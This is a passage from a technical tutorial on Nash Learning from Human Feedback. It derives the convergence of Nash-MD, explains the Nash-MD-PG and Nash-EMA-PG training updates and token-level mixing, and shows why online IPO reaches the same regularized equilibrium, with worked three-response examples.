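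KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ₊₁) − KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ) = log( Σ_y πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)) ) − η/2

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Here the average of the logarithms is η · P(πₜ ≻ πₜ) = η/2, so the right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when all responses tie. Otherwise, each step moves the policy outwards. Near the equilibrium of the example, one lap with η = 1 takes about 63 steps, and each lap is about 37% wider than the one before. With η = 0.1, a lap takes ten times as many steps and widens by about 3%.

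Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (2018) shows where this drift leads. ("Multiplicative weights" is another name for mirror descent with KL divergence.) Suppose an equilibrium with all probabilities positive exists and the run does not start at one. Then, with any constant step up to 1/4, at least one probability is always close to zero from some point on, though which one may change. Cheung also showed that when this equilibrium is the only one and the step is small enough, at least two of the probabilities repeatedly fall below any given positive level and then recover. In a language model, some kinds of response would almost disappear from the output and later return. Decreasing the steps does not always prevent the drift. Bailey and Piliouras, in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018), independently proved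 the outward movement and extended the result to some decreasing step sizes.

The oldest remedy is to average. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player gives the best response to the uniform mixture of all the opponent's past policies:

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of P(π ≻ π̄ₜ), where π̄ₜ = (π₁ + … + πₜ) / t

The average π̄ₜ converges to an equilibrium in constant-sum games, but the individual policies don't always converge. In the example, the best response is a single answer unless answers tie, so the player keeps switching between A, B and C, and only the long-run frequencies approach 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Fictitious play also has the storage problem of any average policy, whereas Nash-MD needs to store only πₜ and μ.

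A KL penalty removes the circling without any averaging. Let π_τ be the regularized equilibrium, and let the policy follow the penalized payoff in very small steps. Repeating the calculation with the fixed-point equation for π_τ gives

d/dt KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ) = −τ · [ KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ) + KL(πₜ ‖ π_τ) ]

The preference terms cancel again, and the remaining term is negative everywhere except at π_τ. The distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τt), and the loop becomes an inward spiral. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) uses the same idea in games with hidden information, adding a policy-dependent term to the reward to lead players to the equilibrium. Nash-MD has to converge with finite steps, each of which adds some outward drift.

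### Current policy or mixture as the opponent?

Online mirror descent, the standard algorithm for such problems, can also be applied to the regularized game. It measures how the penalized payoff against πₜ changes with the probability of each response. Up to a constant, that is P(y ≻ πₜ) − τ · log(πₜ(y)/μ(y)). The update multiplies πₜ(y) by the exponential of η times this quantity. Collecting the powers of πₜ and μ gives

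πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ))

The geometric mixture appears here without anyone having put it in. Written as optimization problems, the two algorithms differ in one symbol:

- Online mirror descent: πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ η · P(π ≻ πₜ) − KL(π ‖ mₜ) ]
- Nash-MD: πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ η · P(π ≻ mₜ) − KL(π ‖ mₜ) ]

Both stay close to the mixture. Online mirror descent plays against the current policy, and Nash-MD plays against the mixture.

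With small steps, online mirror descent and Nash-MD differ only slightly. On the running example, both take the same first step from the uniform policy, because the mixture and the current policy are the same there. The second step gives (0.377, 0.309, 0.314) for online mirror descent and (0.377, 0.310, 0.313) for Nash-MD. Any policy that online mirror descent leaves unchanged satisfies the fixed-point equation exactly, so with η = 1 online mirror descent converges to the equilibrium in this example, without the small offset of Nash-MD.

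Nash-MD and online mirror descent behave differently when the steps are larger. At ητ = 1 the mixture is just μ, and online mirror descent becomes the repeated substitution that spirals outwards in this example when τ = 0.1. With the same step size, Nash-MD returns the best response to μ every time, about (0.576, 0.212, 0.212), which is stable but isn't the equilibrium.

The choice of opponent matters most in the convergence proof, where it lets all the game's terms combine into a single regularized payoff.

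### The convergence proof

Theorem 1 of Munos and colleagues bounds the distance from the regularized equilibrium π_τ to the current policy. For any step with ητ at most 1, it states that

**KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ) + 2η²**

Each step removes a fraction ητ of the distance and adds an error of at most 2η². The proof starts with the distance to the mixture, then analyzes the mirror-descent step, and finally uses the fact that π_τ is an equilibrium. Below, m stands for mₜ.

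**Distance to the mixture.** By definition,

log m(y) = (1−ητ) · log πₜ(y) + ητ · log μ(y) − log Z

where Z is the normalizing constant. Subtract both sides from log π(y), for any policy π, and average over responses drawn from π:

KL(π ‖ m) = (1−ητ) · KL(π ‖ πₜ) + ητ · KL(π ‖ μ) + log Z

To bound log Z, set π equal to m. The left side becomes zero, so

log Z = −(1−ητ) · KL(m ‖ πₜ) − ητ · KL(m ‖ μ) ≤ −ητ · KL(m ‖ μ)

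Munos and colleagues reach the same bound through Jensen's inequality. Putting it back with π = π_τ gives the lemma:

KL(π_τ ‖ m) ≤ (1−ητ) · KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ) + ητ · KL(π_τ ‖ μ) − ητ · KL(m ‖ μ)

**The mirror-descent step.** The new policy is m(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m)) divided by its own normalizing constant Z'. Taking logarithms and averaging over π_τ gives

KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ₊₁) = KL(π_τ ‖ m) − η · P(π_τ ≻ m) + log Z'

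Here Z' is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ m)) over responses drawn from m. The exponent always lies between 0 and η, and its average is η · P(m ≻ m) = η/2. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, says that for a quantity confined to an interval of length η, the logarithm of its average exponential exceeds its plain average by at most η²/8. Therefore

KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π_τ ‖ m) + η · [1/2 − P(π_τ ≻ m)] + η²/8

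Munos and colleagues use a more general inequality from their earlier work here. It also covers measures of closeness other than KL divergence, but it leaves an error of 2η², which is sixteen times larger. Their published theorem uses this larger error.

**The cancellation.** Insert the lemma into this inequality, with the published error term:

KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1−ητ) · KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ) + η · [ 1/2 − P(π_τ ≻ m) + τ · KL(π_τ ‖ μ) − τ · KL(m ‖ μ) ] + 2η²

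The last three terms in the square brackets equal −P_τ(π_τ ≻ m), the negative of the regularized payoff to π_τ against m. Since π_τ is the equilibrium of the regularized game, this payoff is at least one half against any opponent. The bracket is therefore at most zero, and dropping it gives the inequality in the theorem.

The win rates and penalties in the bracket form a regularized payoff because both refer to the same policy m. With online mirror descent, the win rates would be against πₜ but the penalties would still involve m, so the bracket would not be a regularized payoff and would need a separate bound.

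**From one step to many.** With a fixed η, repeating the inequality T times gives

KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1−ητ)^T · KL(π_τ ‖ π₀) + 2η/τ

The first term dies away geometrically, but the second is a floor that more steps cannot lower. To remove it, the theorem lets the step size shrink as ηₜ = 2/(τ(t+2)). The mixing weight ηₜτ is then 2/(t+2), which starts at 1 and falls to 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. In the first step the mixture is μ itself, so the starting policy has no effect and the inequality reduces to

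KL(π_τ ‖ π₁) ≤ 2η₀² = 2/τ²

For later steps, assume that the distance at step t is at most 8/(τ²(t+1)), which holds at t = 1 because 2/τ² is less than 4/τ². The one-step inequality then gives

KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ t/(t+2) · 8/(τ²(t+1)) + 8/(τ²(t+2)²) = 8/(τ²(t+2)) · [ t/(t+1) + 1/(t+2) ]

The bracket is less than 1, because 1/(t+2) is smaller than 1/(t+1). The distance at step t+1 is therefore at most 8/(τ²(t+2)), which is the assumption moved one step forward. By induction,

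**KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T+1))**

This is a last-iterate guarantee. When there are many prompts, Munos and colleagues run the same update separately for each one, and the bound holds with the KL divergence averaged over prompts.

### How many steps does the bound require?

With τ = 0.1, the bound is 800/(T+1), so it takes about 80,000 steps to guarantee a KL divergence of 0.01. Pinsker's inequality bounds differences in probability by the square root of half the KL divergence, so the policy's win rate against any opponent is then within about 7 percentage points of the equilibrium's.

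The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty τ shrinks, because the bound is proportional to 1/τ². For τ = 0.008, the bound after 10,000 steps is about 12.5. By Pinsker's inequality, win rates could then differ by up to 250 percentage points, but they can never differ by more than 100, so the bound is uninformative. Hoeffding's smaller error term divides both the bound and the number of steps needed by sixteen. This reduces the 80,000 steps to 5,000 and the 12.5 to 0.78, which still allows a difference of more than 60 points.

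On the running example, Nash-MD does far better than its bound. With the theorem's schedule and τ = 0.1, ten steps bring the policy to about (0.467, 0.175, 0.357), at a KL divergence of 0.002 from the equilibrium. The bound at that point is 73. The uniform reference policy μ is only 0.05 away from the equilibrium, so the bound guarantees no improvement over μ until about step 16,000. The bound has to hold for every possible preference table, so it is loose for most of them. Three responses with moderate majorities are an easy case, and the example does not show how many steps a larger game would take.

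Later analyses improve the dependence on T. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) compare Nash-MD, listed with the geometric decay and floor derived above, with newer algorithms that have geometric decay but no floor. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence for another mirror-descent algorithm, with a rate that depends on the structure of the preferences.

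### What the theorem assumes

The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses or on μ_min, the smallest nonzero probability that μ gives to any response. Munos and colleagues present the independence from μ_min as an advantage over MTPO, an algorithm by Shani and colleagues (2024) for conversations with several turns. MTPO uses the online mirror-descent update, and its proven convergence rate depends on 1/μ_min. For a language model, 1/μ_min is extremely large, although it would matter much less if only its logarithm entered the guarantee.

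For single responses, however, the difference seems to lie more in the proofs than in the algorithms. If online mirror descent starts at μ, its update keeps the log-ratios log(πₜ(y)/μ(y)) of any two responses within 1/τ of each other, however small μ_min is. Replacing πₜ with mₜ as the opponent therefore changes any win rate by at most η/4. The bracket in the proof then has an error of at most η/2, which adds η²/2 to the bound on each step. With the η²/8 from Hoeffding's lemma, the total is still below 2η², so online mirror descent satisfies the same inequality as Nash-MD. Playing against the mixture shortens the proof and removes the need to track these ratios, but it is not necessary for a 1/T rate without μ_min.

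The remaining assumptions are harder to satisfy. The theorem assumes a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for every response and can set each one freely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, too many to store separately. A neural network computes their probabilities from shared weights, so raising the probability of one response also changes others. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the objective loses its convexity when it is treated as a function of the weights instead of the probabilities, and that without further assumptions, gradient steps are not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

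The theorem also assumes exact preferences. Each update uses P(y ≻ mₜ), the true average win rate of y against the mixture, for every response y. In practice, engineers would estimate this from a few sampled opponents and a learned preference model. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues includes no result for Nash-MD on how such noise affects convergence. Sampling the opponent is also difficult, because normalizing the geometric mixture requires a sum over all responses. The version of Nash-MD that trains a language model therefore approximates the mixture one token at a time.

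## How is Nash-MD used to train a language model?

To train a language model, Munos and colleagues replaced the exact calculations in Nash-MD with sampled responses, gradient steps on the network's weights, and a mixture computed one token at a time. They call the result Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning technique that makes a sampled output more likely if it did well and less likely if it did badly.

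### One training step

Write π_θ for the policy computed by a network with weights θ. One step of Nash-MD-PG goes as follows.

1. Draw a prompt x from the training set.
2. Sample a response y from π_θ, and a second response y' from a geometric mixture of π_θ and μ that gives μ the weight β.
3. Give x, y and y' to the preference model, which returns P(y ≻ y' | x).
4. Change θ by a small multiple of

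**∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) · [ P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ · log(π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x)) ]**

The first factor is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The bracket is a number that sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative value makes y less likely. The second response y' affects only this number, because training treats the opponent as fixed even though the mixture depends on θ. Reward-model RLHF can use the same update with a reward in place of P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2.

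To see the size of one update, take responses A, B and C again, with a uniform μ and τ = 0.1. Let the policy store one adjustable number, a logit, for each response, and compute probabilities by exponentiating the logits and rescaling. Suppose it currently gives A probability 0.5 and B and C 0.25 each. The policy samples C, and the mixture samples A. The preference model returns P(C ≻ A) = 0.6, and the log-ratio for C is log(0.25/0.333) ≈ −0.288, so the bracket is

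0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.288 ≈ 0.129

For this kind of policy, the gradient of log π(C) is −0.5 for A's logit, −0.25 for B's and +0.75 for C's. With a learning rate of 1, the logits change by −0.064, −0.032 and +0.097. C's probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.279, and A's falls from 0.5 to about 0.475.

A single comparison is noisy. If the mixture had produced B instead of A, the preference model would have returned 0.3, the bracket would have been −0.171, and the step would have made C less likely. Averaged over opponents from a mixture with β = 0.5, the bracket is about 0.018 for A, −0.037 for B and 0.012 for C. Over many steps, probability therefore moves from B to A and C. Engineers reduce the noise by averaging over a batch of prompts. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) used batches of 32 in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*.

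Subtracting 1/2 also reduces noise. It leaves the average update unchanged, because the average of ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) over responses drawn from π_θ is zero. Without it, the updates would push up the probability of almost every sampled response, and only the differences in size between them would distinguish better responses from worse ones. Many reinforcement learning methods train an extra network to predict the value to subtract, called a baseline. Here 1/2 is a natural choice that needs no training, because any response has a win rate of 1/2 against itself.

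The KL term is a sum over tokens. Suppose y has 50 tokens, each 20% more likely under the policy than under μ. The log-ratio is then 50 × ln 1.2 ≈ 9.1. With τ = 0.008, which Munos and colleagues chose after trying four values, the penalty is 0.073. For a response that wins with probability 0.7, the bracketed term is then 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.073 = 0.127, which is still positive. A token cannot affect the terms for tokens before it, so an implementation can leave those terms out of that token's update, which reduces the noise further.

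Munos and colleagues also describe a version without a preference model. A person compares y with y' during training, and the update uses 1 or 0 in place of the predicted probability. This avoids the preference model's errors, but people must be available to judge each pair as soon as the policy generates it.

### Mixing one token at a time

The difficult part of the step is sampling y'. The mixture that Nash-MD calls for gives a whole response the probability

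m(y | x) = π_θ(y | x)^(1−β) · μ(y | x)^β / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. An ordinary weighted average of two policies would be easy to sample: toss a weighted coin, then generate the whole response with whichever policy it selects. That does not work for a geometric mixture, which favours responses that both policies find likely.

Nash-MD-PG instead mixes the current policy and the reference policy at each token. Both networks take the prompt and the tokens written so far and produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler adds 1−β times the current policy's logits to β times the reference's, converts the result into probabilities, and draws the next token. The normalizing sum at each token covers only the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens.

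This gives a different distribution from m, as a two-token example shows. Suppose that the first token is "Thanks" or "Sorry" and the second is "again" or "everyone". Both policies choose each first token half the time. After "Thanks" they also agree, giving each second token probability 0.5. After "Sorry", π gives "again" probability 0.9 and μ gives it 0.1. With β = 0.5, the results are

| Response | π | μ | Whole-response mixture | Token-level mixture |
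|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Thanks everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Sorry again | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Sorry everyone | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

The whole-response mixture starts with "Sorry" only 37.5% of the time because the two policies give different probabilities to what follows. The token-level mixture sets the probability of the first token without accounting for this difference. After "Sorry", the mixed probabilities of the second token sum to only 0.6, so the token-level mixture divides them by 0.6. This rescaling cancels the reduction in the probability of "Sorry" that occurs in the whole-response mixture.

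The effect can accumulate in longer responses. The sum before rescaling never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 only where the policies agree (or where β is 0 or 1). If the sum is 0.99 at each of 100 tokens in one response and 1 at every token in another, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is about 2.7 times higher under the token-level mixture than under the whole-response mixture. Munos and colleagues left the analysis of this difference to future work.

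### Departures from the theorem

Nash-MD-PG also loses the convergence guarantee because it works with shared weights and sampled comparisons. Its remaining departures from the tabular algorithm are choices that simplify training:

- Each Nash-MD step solves an optimization problem exactly, with the mixture held fixed. Nash-MD-PG takes one gradient step on that problem and then forms a new mixture.
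- In Nash-MD, the mixing weight is ητ and falls to zero as the steps shrink. In Nash-MD-PG, β is a constant that engineers choose separately from τ.
- The opponent comes from the token-level mixture instead of m.

There seems to be another difference, since Nash-MD penalizes distance from the mixture and Nash-MD-PG penalizes distance from μ. Munos and colleagues show that for a single gradient step the two penalties point in the same direction. Let πₜ be the current policy and m the exact mixture built from it. The identity from the convergence proof, with β in place of ητ, is

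KL(π ‖ m) = (1−β) · KL(π ‖ πₜ) + β · KL(π ‖ μ) + log Z

Now take the gradient with respect to the weights of π, at the point where π equals πₜ. The first term is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient vanishes. The last term is constant because m is fixed. What remains is

∇KL(π ‖ m) = β · ∇KL(π ‖ μ)

The first gradient step on Nash-MD's objective is therefore η · ∇P(π ≻ m) − β · ∇KL(π ‖ μ). If β = ητ, this step equals η times the average Nash-MD-PG update with an exact mixture. But the experiments use values such as β = 0.125 and τ = 0.008, which would require η to be about 16, so these values do not correspond to one Nash-MD step of moderate size.

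The argument covers only the first step, because after that π differs from πₜ and the gradient of KL(π ‖ πₜ) is no longer zero. A more faithful implementation would hold πₜ and m fixed for many gradient steps and update both only once the inner problem was nearly solved. Munos and colleagues mention this option but argue that the simpler version keeps the important features, which are playing against the mixture and staying close to it.

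### What β does

At β = 0 the mixture is the current policy, so Nash-MD-PG is self-play with a KL penalty. Munos and colleagues did not expect the last iterate to converge, even with a tabular policy, but the bound derived above for online mirror descent suggests that it does converge in the tabular case if the steps are small enough. At β = 1 the opponent is always μ, so training leads to a best response to μ, and another policy may be able to beat that response easily.

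To see where training stops for values in between, assume that the policy can set every response's probability freely and that opponents come from the exact mixture m. The average update is zero only when the bracket, averaged over opponents, is the same for every response. This gives the same stopping condition as tabular Nash-MD with a fixed step size:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m) / τ)

Calandriello and colleagues prove that m is itself an equilibrium, for a stronger penalty. Put this expression for π into the definition of the mixture:

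m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β
∝ [μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m) / τ)]^(1−β) · μ(y)^β
= μ(y) · exp((1−β) · P(y ≻ m) / τ)

The two exponents of μ add up to one, and m appears on both sides. This is the fixed-point equation of the regularized game with τ/(1−β) in place of τ, which has only one solution, so m must be the equilibrium for regularization strength τ/(1−β).

The table below lists the stopping points for the running example with τ = 0.1. Probabilities are in the order A, B, C, and the last column shows how often the best opponent, which always answers A, beats the trained policy.

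| β | Trained policy π | Mixture m | Strength for m | Best opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.437, 0.196, 0.366) | same as π | 0.1 | 52.2% |
| 0.125 | (0.452, 0.191, 0.357) | (0.438, 0.206, 0.356) | 0.114 | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | (0.511, 0.181, 0.308) | (0.422, 0.251, 0.327) | 0.2 | 52.4% |
| 1 | (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) | uniform | no finite value | 54.2% |

The trained policy is the regularized equilibrium for the chosen τ only when β = 0. In this example, a small β does almost no harm, and even β = 0.5 makes the policy only slightly easier to beat. An engineer who wants the equilibrium for a particular regularization strength could train with τ set to (1−β) times that strength and then deploy the mixture, but this would require running two networks for every token. The proposition also requires the exact mixture. With token-level mixing, m no longer satisfies the first line of the proof,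 so the proposition is only an approximation for language models. It also doesn't show that training reaches the stopping point.

Calandriello and colleagues point to a benefit that may justify the shift: β keeps the opponent's responses closer to the data, where a preference model is usually more reliable. A larger β should also reduce the circling of plain self-play, because only a fraction 1−β of any change in the policy's log-probabilities carries over to the opponent. On the summarization task, Munos and colleagues found that β values from 0.125 to 0.375 worked best.

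### An opponent made from past weights

Munos and colleagues also tried Nash-EMA-PG, in which the opponent is a network whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past weights:

θ̄ₜ = (1−β) · θₜ + β · θ̄ₜ₋₁

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" prints this formula with the initial weights θ₀ in place of θ̄ₜ₋₁, but describes it as a recursive average of past weights, which requires the previous average. At β = 0 the method is self-play, and at β = 1 the opponent keeps its initial weights. The paper reports results for β = 0.999 and 0.9995, which average over roughly the last 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

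Nash-EMA-PG is based on fictitious play, but it averages the weights of past policies instead of the policies themselves. Earlier deep learning work suggested that this could be a reasonable first approximation. But the two averages differ, so Nash-EMA-PG is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, whether developers keep the last policy or the one with averaged weights.

### Other penalties in the same loss

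Nash-MD depends on measuring distance from μ by KL(π ‖ μ). The weighted sum of KL(π ‖ πₜ) and KL(π ‖ μ) collapses into a single divergence from a geometric mixture, and another measure of distance from μ would not in general combine with KL(π ‖ πₜ) in this way. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, avoid the mixture altogether by adding the penalty directly to a self-play loss. RSPO stands for regularized self-play policy optimization, and its loss is

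E[ ( log(π_θ(y)/πₜ(y)) − η · (P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2) )² ] + λ · R(π_θ, μ)

The average E is over responses y drawn from the current policy πₜ. An exact step of plain mirror descent changes the log-probability of y by η · P(y ≻ πₜ) minus a normalizing term, which is close to η/2 when η is small. The squared part of the loss uses regression to fit the network to that change. On its own, it is the loss of SPPO, a self-play method without a penalty. The penalty R can be any suitable measure of distance from μ, and λ sets its weight. Developers can therefore try a new penalty without changing how they sample responses.

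With R = KL(π_θ ‖ μ), the first gradient step of RSPO is proportional to

E[ ∇_θ log π_θ(y) · ( P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2 − (λ/2η) · log(π_θ(y)/μ(y)) ) ]

This is the average Nash-MD-PG update with β = 0 and τ = λ/(2η). Tang and colleagues show that replacing P(y ≻ πₜ) with the win rate against the mixture gives the update for other values of β. Nash-MD-PG is therefore a special case of their framework as long as the responses come from the policy being updated.

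They also use an existing result for magnetic mirror descent to prove last-iterate convergence to the equilibrium of the game with penalty R. The proof requires a small enough step size and a penalty that curves at least as strongly as the KL divergence that keeps π near πₜ. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ μ), satisfies this condition, but forward KL, KL(μ ‖ π), does not satisfy it everywhere. If π gives two responses more probability than μ does, forward KL curves too weakly as probability moves between them, so the theorem does not automatically cover it.

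The choice of penalty still matters in practice. Reverse KL mainly discourages responses that are rare under μ, whereas forward KL discourages the policy from dropping responses that μ produces. Tang and colleagues found that a stronger forward KL penalty shortened two language models' responses, while reverse KL increased how often a judge preferred them.

### Cost and software

Nash-MD-PG keeps three networks in memory: the policy, the frozen reference μ and the frozen preference model. The policy takes up the most memory per parameter because training also stores its gradients and the optimizer's running statistics. Reward-model RLHF also needs three networks, with a reward model in place of the preference model, and some versions add a fourth that predicts the baseline. DPO needs only the policy and μ. Nash-EMA-PG needs four because it stores averaged weights in addition to μ.

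For each prompt, Nash-MD generates two new responses, y and y', and queries the preference model once. Only y contributes a gradient. Each token of y takes one pass through the policy, while each token of y' takes one pass through the policy and one through μ. For responses of equal length, sampling therefore takes three passes per token position, compared with two in self-play and one in RLHF with a single response per prompt.

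In the summarization experiments, the policy and μ each had 770 million parameters, and the preference model had 3 billion. Calandriello and colleagues trained their online methods, including Nash-MD-PG, on 16 of Google's TPU v5e chips, where 20,000 steps took about 24 hours. At 32 prompts per step, their full runs of 30,000 steps would use 960,000 prompts and generate 1.92 million responses.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, includes a Nash-MD trainer in TRL, its library for fine-tuning language models. The trainer needs only a dataset of prompts, since the policy generates the responses during training. The example in *Nash-MD Trainer* trains a half-billion-parameter model in about three hours on eight GPUs. The mixing weight is 0.5 by default, higher than the range that worked best for Munos and colleagues, and users can set a different value for each epoch. TRL's "beta"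 setting is the weight of the KL penalty, written τ here.

In September 2025, the Nash-MD trainer was part of TRL's main package, and users could supply either a reward model or a judge that compares two responses directly. By August 2026, it had moved to TRL's experimental area, where features may change or disappear in any release. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* lists DPO and reward modeling among the library's stable trainers, but not Nash-MD. The documented trainer now accepts only a reward model, so it can't represent the cyclic preferences that motivated NLHF.

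## Why does online IPO reach the same equilibrium?

Nash-MD-PG generates two responses for each prompt but computes a gradient for only one. Online IPO trains on both, using a squared loss instead of a reinforcement learning update, and its stopping point is the regularized equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues obtained online IPO by making one change to identity preference optimization (IPO). Azar and colleagues had introduced IPO in 2023 as an alternative to DPO and did not design it to solve a game.

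### The offline loss

In its original form, IPO learns from a fixed dataset of comparisons. Let ν be the policy that generated the responses in the dataset. The objective is to beat ν as often as possible while staying close to the reference policy μ:

maximize over π: P(π ≻ ν) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ)

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this as the ordinary RLHF objective with a different reward. The reward of a response is its win rate against ν, so the method needs no Bradley–Terry score. The exact solution has the usual form:

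π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ ν) / τ)

This policy is the best response to one fixed opponent, as *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out, but another opponent may still beat it.

To turn the solution into a loss, write s(y) for the log-ratio log(π(y)/μ(y)). For any two responses, the solution satisfies

s(y) − s(y') = [P(y ≻ ν) − P(y' ≻ ν)] / τ

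We could fit a policy to this equation by least squares if we knew the win rates on the right. The dataset contains only the winner of each pair, but that is enough. Let I be 1 if y beat y' and 0 if it lost, and use (I − 1/2)/τ as the target in place of the right-hand side. The target is then 1/(2τ) when y won and −1/(2τ) when it lost. Listing the winner first gives the IPO loss:

**E[ ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) − 1/(2τ) )² ]**

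The replacement works because the target affects the gradient only through the average of its product with s(y) − s(y'). With y held fixed, I averages to P(y ≻ ν), so the s(y) part of the product averages to E[s(y) · (P(y ≻ ν) − 1/2)]/τ. The s(y') part contributes the same amount by symmetry. The exact win rates give the same total, because P(y' ≻ ν) averages to 1/2 over responses y' from ν. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, provided both responses in each pair are drawn independently from ν.

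The fixed target also limits how far the policy can move from μ. If A beats B in every comparison in the dataset, DPO's loss keeps falling as A's probability grows relative to B's, whatever the value of τ. IPO's loss is lowest when the gap in log-ratios is 1/(2τ), or 5 for τ = 0.1, and rises beyond that.

Another weakness of both IPO and DPO is that their losses depend only on probability ratios between responses in the dataset. If ν never produces a response, the loss doesn't limit that response's probability. Calandriello and colleagues show that offline DPO then has infinitely many solutions, including some that give the sampled responses almost no probability. The same argument applies to offline IPO.

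### Sampling from the current policy

Online IPO uses the current policy in place of ν. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a prompt, and sample two responses y and y' independently from the current policy.
2. Give both to the preference model, which returns p = P(y ≻ y').
3. Take a gradient step on the IPO loss, giving weight p to the version in which y is the winner and weight 1 − p to the version in which y' is.

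The weighted loss equals (s(y) − s(y') − (p − 1/2)/τ)² up to a constant, so the probability p replaces the label I.

The gradient in step 3 treats the two responses as fixed data, even though the policy generated them. If the gradient also passed through the sampling, training could lower the loss by changing which pairs the policy generates. For example, with two possible responses and a uniform μ, a pair with one of each has a more predictable winner than a pair of identical responses, so its loss is lower. The extra gradient would then move probability back towards the losing response.

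To find where online IPO stops, suppose we froze the sampling policy at πₜ and minimized the loss completely. That is offline IPO with ν = πₜ, and its solution is proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ πₜ)/τ). If the policy can set every probability freely, its gradient is zero exactly when it already equals that solution:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ)

This is the fixed-point equation of the regularized game, and the regularized equilibrium is its only solution. Calandriello and colleagues call the equilibrium the minimizer of the online IPO loss, but "stationary point" is more accurate because the loss changes whenever the policy does.

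On the running example with a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, offline IPO on pairs from μ gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.576, 0.212, 0.212), while online IPO converges to (0.437, 0.196, 0.366). For each pair, the table shows the average target, (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ, and the gap in log-ratios that each method reaches.

| Comparison | Average target | Offline IPO | Online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
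| B over C | 2 | 0.00 | −0.62 |
| C over A | 1 | −1.00 | −0.18 |

The targets sum to 6, but the gaps must sum to zero around the cycle, so no policy can meet all three. With pairs from the uniform μ, least squares spreads the error evenly and subtracts 2 from each target. With pairs from the current policy, comparisons between common responses count for more. At the equilibrium, C is nearly twice as common as B, so A's win over B counts for less than it did in the offline case.

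A matching stationary point does not prove that training gets there. An engineer could, for instance, sample a large batch from the current policy, minimize the loss completely, and then repeat with a new batch. This is the repeated substitution that spirals away from the equilibrium when τ = 0.1. Starting from the uniform policy, the first four rounds give

- (0.576, 0.212, 0.212)
- (0.516, 0.092, 0.393)
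- (0.323, 0.170, 0.507)
- (0.331, 0.345, 0.324)

and the last of these is almost back at the start. Small steps with fresh pairs each time behave better, and close to the equilibrium they do lead inwards if the gradients are exact.

### The same direction as self-play

Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the two methods agree away from the equilibrium. At any policy, the expected online IPO step points in the same direction as a self-play step. Write g(y) for ∇_θ log π_θ(y), and d(y, y') for the error inside the squared loss:

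d(y, y') = s(y) − s(y') − (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ

Differentiating the expected loss L gives

∇L = 2 · E[ d(y, y') · (g(y) − g(y')) ]

Swapping y and y' reverses the sign of d. Since both responses come from the same policy, the g(y') term contributes exactly as much as the g(y) term, so

∇L = 4 · E[ d(y, y') · g(y) ]

Now average over y' with y held fixed. P(y ≻ y') becomes P(y ≻ π), and s(y') becomes KL(π ‖ μ), which is the same for every y. Because g(y) averages to zero over responses from π, terms that don't depend on y drop out. A descent step therefore follows

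**−∇L = (4/τ) · E[ g(y) · ( P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τ · s(y) ) ]**

The average on the right is the expected Nash-MD-PG update with β = 0. The argument doesn't rely on a separate probability for each response, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a table. Because its weights are shared, a network can still have a stationary point that is not the equilibrium.

The factor 4/τ matters only for the learning rate. (The published proof counts each pair in one order instead of two, which gives 2/τ.) In their code, Calandriello and colleagues minimize

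τ · (s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))² − log(π(y⁺) / π(y⁻))

This is the IPO loss multiplied by τ, without its constants, so the preference part of the gradient does not grow as τ shrinks.

### Learning from both responses

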